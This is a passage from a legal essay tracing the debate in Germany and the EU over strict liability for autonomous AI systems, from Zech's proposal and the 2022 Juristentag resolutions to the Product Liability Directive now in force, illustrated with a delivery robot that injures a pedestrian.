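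Beckers and Teubner, in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, also propose a fund for harm from networked AI systems, which they call swarms. They would combine it with two liability regimes, one for autonomous software agents and one for close interactions between people and AI. Which of the three applies would depend on the kind of system. Zech, by contrast, would start with strict liability even for networked robots and turn to insurance only when liability stops working.

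Zech ends the 2020 article with a three-stage plan. In the short term, he relies on the courts, with product liability playing a large part. In the medium term, legislators should consider strict liability for certain clearly defined systems. To classify these systems, he refers to the "criticality pyramid" of the Datenethikkommission, a German government commission on data ethics. In the long term, if people can no longer avoid digital systems in daily life, there should be a debate about an "AI accident insurance". He gives no dates for these stages and doesn't say how many untraceable accidents it would take to move from the second to the third.

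## What did the Juristentag resolve, and did lawmakers follow?

In Bonn in September 2022, the congress's civil law division voted for new strict liability for manufacturers and operators of autonomous digital systems. This matched Zech's proposal in principle, but the division wanted separate rules for each sector instead of his single rule, and it included consumers. By December 2026, neither Germany nor the EU had introduced such a liability, although a reform of product liability met some of the division's smaller demands.

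Three speakers opened the debate, each with a set of theses. They were Renata Jungo Brüngger, a lawyer and company board member from Stuttgart; Ina Ebert, a professor from Munich and Kiel; and Thomas Riehm, a professor from Passau (Deutscher Juristentag, proceedings, contents list). Gerhard Wagner, who teaches civil law and economics at Humboldt University in Berlin, chaired the division. In his closing remarks, he called the resolutions "astonishingly progressive" by the congress's standards, according to Koster (2022).

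### What the division voted for

According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, the division recommended in resolution 6 that manufacturers of autonomous digital systems be liable even if the product has no defect. In resolution 7b, it added that legislators should impose this liability through special rules for individual kinds of system, graded by autonomy and risk. The manufacturer of the swerving delivery robot would therefore have to pay for the pedestrian's broken wrist, but only once the legislature had passed a rule covering delivery robots.

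The division also wanted courts to help victims without waiting for a statute. According to Koster, it recommended that courts presume a defect, and with it a breach of duty, as soon as an autonomous system has caused damage. If a defect is established, courts should also presume that it caused the injury. The manufacturer could rebut either presumption. Zech had considered a presumption of defect but expected it to bring only partial relief.

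The Juristentag also recommended that the European legislator make clear that the Product Liability Directive covers software, and extend liability for digital products to development risks. The second change would remove the manufacturer's defence that no engineer could have known about the quirk that made the robot swerve. The pedestrian would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, so the change would not go as far as resolution 6, but it would close much of the same liability gap.

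The division recommended two layers of liability for operators. The lower layer is presumed fault (resolution 9), which would apply to operators of all digital systems, however autonomous (resolution 10). It is modelled on the Civil Code's rules for employers and for owners of collapsing buildings. An employer must pay for harm a worker does on the job unless it chose and supervised the worker carefully. Similarly, the parcel company would have to pay for harm its robot causes unless it could prove that it had taken proper care.

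The upper layer is strict liability modelled on that of a car keeper (resolution 13b). It would apply where running a system involves considerable danger to other people and their property, as running a car or an aircraft does. Both consumers and businesses would be liable (resolution 14c), and legislators should again write the rules sector by sector (resolution 15b).

In resolution 16, the division rejected making the system itself liable as an "e-person", as Zech had done. Wagner (2023), in *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter*, argues that a robot could pay damages only if the manufacturer or operator gave it capital or bought insurance for it, so the law may as well hold them liable directly. If only the robot were liable, victims would bear any loss beyond its capital or insurance.

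### Where the division departed from Zech

The congress published no reasons for its resolutions, as the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ notes, so the differences have to be read off the wording.

| Question | Zech's opinion | The division's resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Are manufacturers liable without a defect? | Yes | Yes (6) |
| Which systems are covered? | All that directly control hardware and can learn or are networked | Those for which legislators write a rule, graded by autonomy and risk (7b, 15b) |
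| Which operators are strictly liable? | Companies whose main business is running digital systems | All operators, including consumers (14c), if the danger resembles that of cars or aircraft (13b) |
| What applies to other operators? | Fault liability, though courts could presume a breach | Presumed fault (9, 10) |

Under the division's version, a large carrier could not avoid liability by arguing that its main business is moving parcels, and a supermarket using a floor-cleaning machine that learns would at least be presumed at fault.

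But the condition in resolution 13b could defeat the pedestrian's claim against the parcel company. A small robot moving along the pavement at walking pace is not obviously as dangerous as a car. If lawmakers decided it isn't, only presumed fault would apply, and the company could rebut that with its maintenance records. For small machines like this one, the division would demand less of professional operators than Zech would. But someone who flies a large drone as a hobby could be strictly liable under resolutions 13b and 14c and not under his proposal.

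The condition is also hard to reconcile with Zech's argument that uncertainty can itself justify strict liability. Resolution 13b requires a considerable danger, which is closer to the test that his critics in the states' working group apply. Resolution 6, which covers manufacturers, has no such condition, so the division went nearly as far as Zech did there. But grading the rules for manufacturers by risk would still require legislators to make the estimates that he wanted to leave to the companies.

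His own position is more mixed than this contrast suggests, since his three-stage plan also classifies systems by a pyramid of risk levels. Beckers and Teubner would also vary the rules, but by how machines and people interact rather than by sector.

Sectoral rules also have a practical weakness, because a new kind of machine has no rule until the legislature writes one, and an old rule may not clearly fit. The question of fit arose even for cars, where German law already has the kind of rule the division wanted for other sectors. Before the 2021 reform, according to Wagner, some legal scholars argued that the keeper's strict liability did not extend to fully autonomous cars, because it tacitly assumed a driver who could influence how the car moved. The legislature had to settle the point. Even after that, in January 2023, the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag (2023), a congress on traffic law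 in Goslar, asked a working group to discuss suitable liability and insurance for accidents with autonomous vehicles.

### The chair's dissent

Wagner's division wanted to tighten liability for both manufacturers and users of autonomous systems. Four months after the congress, he wrote that the law should do so only for manufacturers and leave operators under ordinary fault liability. He reasoned that the user has lost influence over what the system does, while the manufacturer programmed it and can usually still change it through updates.

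Wagner accepts that making operators strictly liable would lead them to use a system less, but thinks a strictly liable manufacturer can achieve the same effect through the price. Suppose the improved fleet from the earlier example makes 500,000 trips a year, with expected harm of €50,000. The manufacturer could charge the operator 10 cents a trip to cover the harm. The operator would then drop any trip worth less than 10 cents, just as it would if it were liable itself.

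Charging per trip is a good answer to the worry that a selling price can't reflect how much the buyer uses the robot. The manufacturer has to be able to measure use, which shouldn't be hard with a networked robot. Charging this way works less well where the operator's decisions change the risk of each trip. Ten cents may be too much for an empty industrial estate and far too little for the pavement outside a school, and the manufacturer may not know which the operator has chosen. A price per trip also doesn't deal with an operator that trains its robots badly.

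Wagner's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the congress's resolutions than to Zech's proposal. Zech had exempted consumers because someone who buys a finished product has no influence. A company that trains a fleet and decides what the fleet connects to does have influence.

Other scholars were more willing to make operators strictly liable. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ reviewed reactions to the European Parliament's 2020 draft and counts Burchardi, Heiss, Borges and Etzkorn among the supporters of strict operator liability and Wagner as the critic. The supporters also argued that greater trust in the technology could increase demand for it, which goes a step beyond Zech's point about public acceptance.

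### The states say no

The German states' working group had already rejected a general strict liability in 2019, before the congress met. It sent a position paper to the European Commission during a consultation in late 2021, and again after the Commission published two draft directives on 28 September 2022. The drafts came out five days after the congress ended, so the vote in Bonn can hardly have influenced them. Neither draft contained a new strict liability. One was for a new Product Liability Directive, and the other was for an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove.

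That omission divided the committees of the Bundesrat, through which the state governments take part in federal legislation. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022) record that its environment committee wanted the federal government to press for strict liability for AI systems operated in the EU. The committee expected that injured consumers would still find it hard to enforce their rights under the Commission's draft. It also argued, much as Zech does, that strict liability would make companies more likely to use only safe systems whose risks they have already assessed.

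This demand was broader than Zech's or the congress's because it was not limited to systems that control hardware. In a second motion, the environment committee listed the losses it thought existing law left uncovered when a victim can't prove fault, including financial loss, non-material harm and damage to the product that contains the AI. The committees for EU affairs and for law proposed instead that the Bundesrat welcome the absence of a new strict liability. Their text would lapse if the chamber accepted either motion from the environment committee.

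On 16 December 2022, the Bundesrat's plenary chose to adopt the text of the EU and legal affairs committees. The Bundesrat (2022) praised the Commission especially for limiting its interference with national civil law, concentrating on victims' problems of proof and not creating a new form of strict liability. It also warned that overly strict or complex rules could keep small and medium-sized companies from innovating.

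Taken alone, this decision did not rule out a German statute on strict liability, since a state government could oppose an EU rewrite of its liability law and still want the Bundestag to change it. But in March 2023 the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ concluded that, whatever the EU did, better rules of evidence were enough and a new strict liability was unnecessary. It also found that the congress's deliberations gave it no reason to change its mind.

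The justice ministers of the states accepted this at their conference in Berlin on 25 and 26 May 2023. The Justizministerkonferenz's *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“* (2023) records that they approved the report and welcomed the absence of new strict liability for manufacturers and operators. They considered the draft AI Liability Directive a coherent answer to victims' difficulties. They were much less enthusiastic about the draft Product Liability Directive, which they thought went very far because it would make evidence easier to obtain and facts easier to prove for every product, with or without AI. They asked the federal justice minister to argue for the working group's demands in Brussels.

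### One directive fails, the other becomes law

The EU then did nearly the opposite of what the ministers had hoped. It did not adopt the AI Liability Directive, which they liked, and it passed the Product Liability Directive with rules of evidence that apply to all products.

In explaining its AI proposal, the European Commission cited a 2020 survey of European companies. Among those that planned to use AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. This is one of the few figures in the debate, but it doesn't show whether these companies feared having to pay more or didn't know what they might have to pay. Only the fear of paying more would count against Zech's proposal.

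The AI Liability Directive would have worked through rules of evidence. If a high-risk AI system had caused damage, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about the system, and a defendant who refused would have been presumed to have breached its duty of care. Once a relevant breach was established, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's behaviour. If the parcel company had failed to install a safety update, for example, the pedestrian would not have had to prove that the missing update made the robot swerve.

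For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found the link "excessively difficult" to prove. The Bundesrat objected that this phrase had no clear meaning because there is no normal level of difficulty to compare it with. The directive also would not have helped the pedestrian against a careful operator, so it would not have closed the gap Zech had found.

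Article 5 of the proposal would have required the Commission to examine, five years after the deadline for national implementation, whether strict liability was appropriate for the operators of certain AI systems. This concerned Wagner, who wanted the idea dropped. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the whole proposal, including the review and the rules making proof easier, because it foresaw no agreement.

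The EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and Germany had to implement it by 9 December 2026. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the government's bill for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week confirms that the bill passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). From 9 December, the new law covers apps, software and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), and consumers can also claim for lost data.

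The directive fully meets the division's demand on software and partly meets its demand for a presumption of defect. The division wanted courts to presume a defect whenever an autonomous system had caused damage. The directive also requires a further ground, for example that the manufacturer failed to disclose evidence, or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The pedestrian has a fair chance of benefiting from the presumption, since she could argue that a robot that swerves into someone on the pavement has obviously malfunctioned.

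On causation, the directive comes closer to what the division wanted. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The directive also helps with machines that change after the sale, because the manufacturer can no longer argue that a defect arose later if it came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer may still have this defence if the parcel company's own training of the machine caused the problem.

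Lawmakers did not adopt the demand on development risks. Manufacturers keep their defence for such risks, though member states may remove it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies this.

Operators' liability has hardly changed. The EU withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made an operator's fault easier to prove, and German lawmakers have not adopted the presumption in resolutions 9 and 10 or the strict liability in resolution 13b. Unless the robot counts as a vehicle under the Road Traffic Act, the pedestrian still has to show that the parcel company was careless. The law has moved in the direction Wagner recommended by placing more liability on manufacturers, but they are still liable only for defective products.

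EU law allows Germany to go further, because the new directive does not affect national liability based on grounds other than a defect. The Bundestag could still make professional operators strictly liable, and it could probably do the same for manufacturers, as long as their liability was based on the danger of the system rather than a defect in the product.
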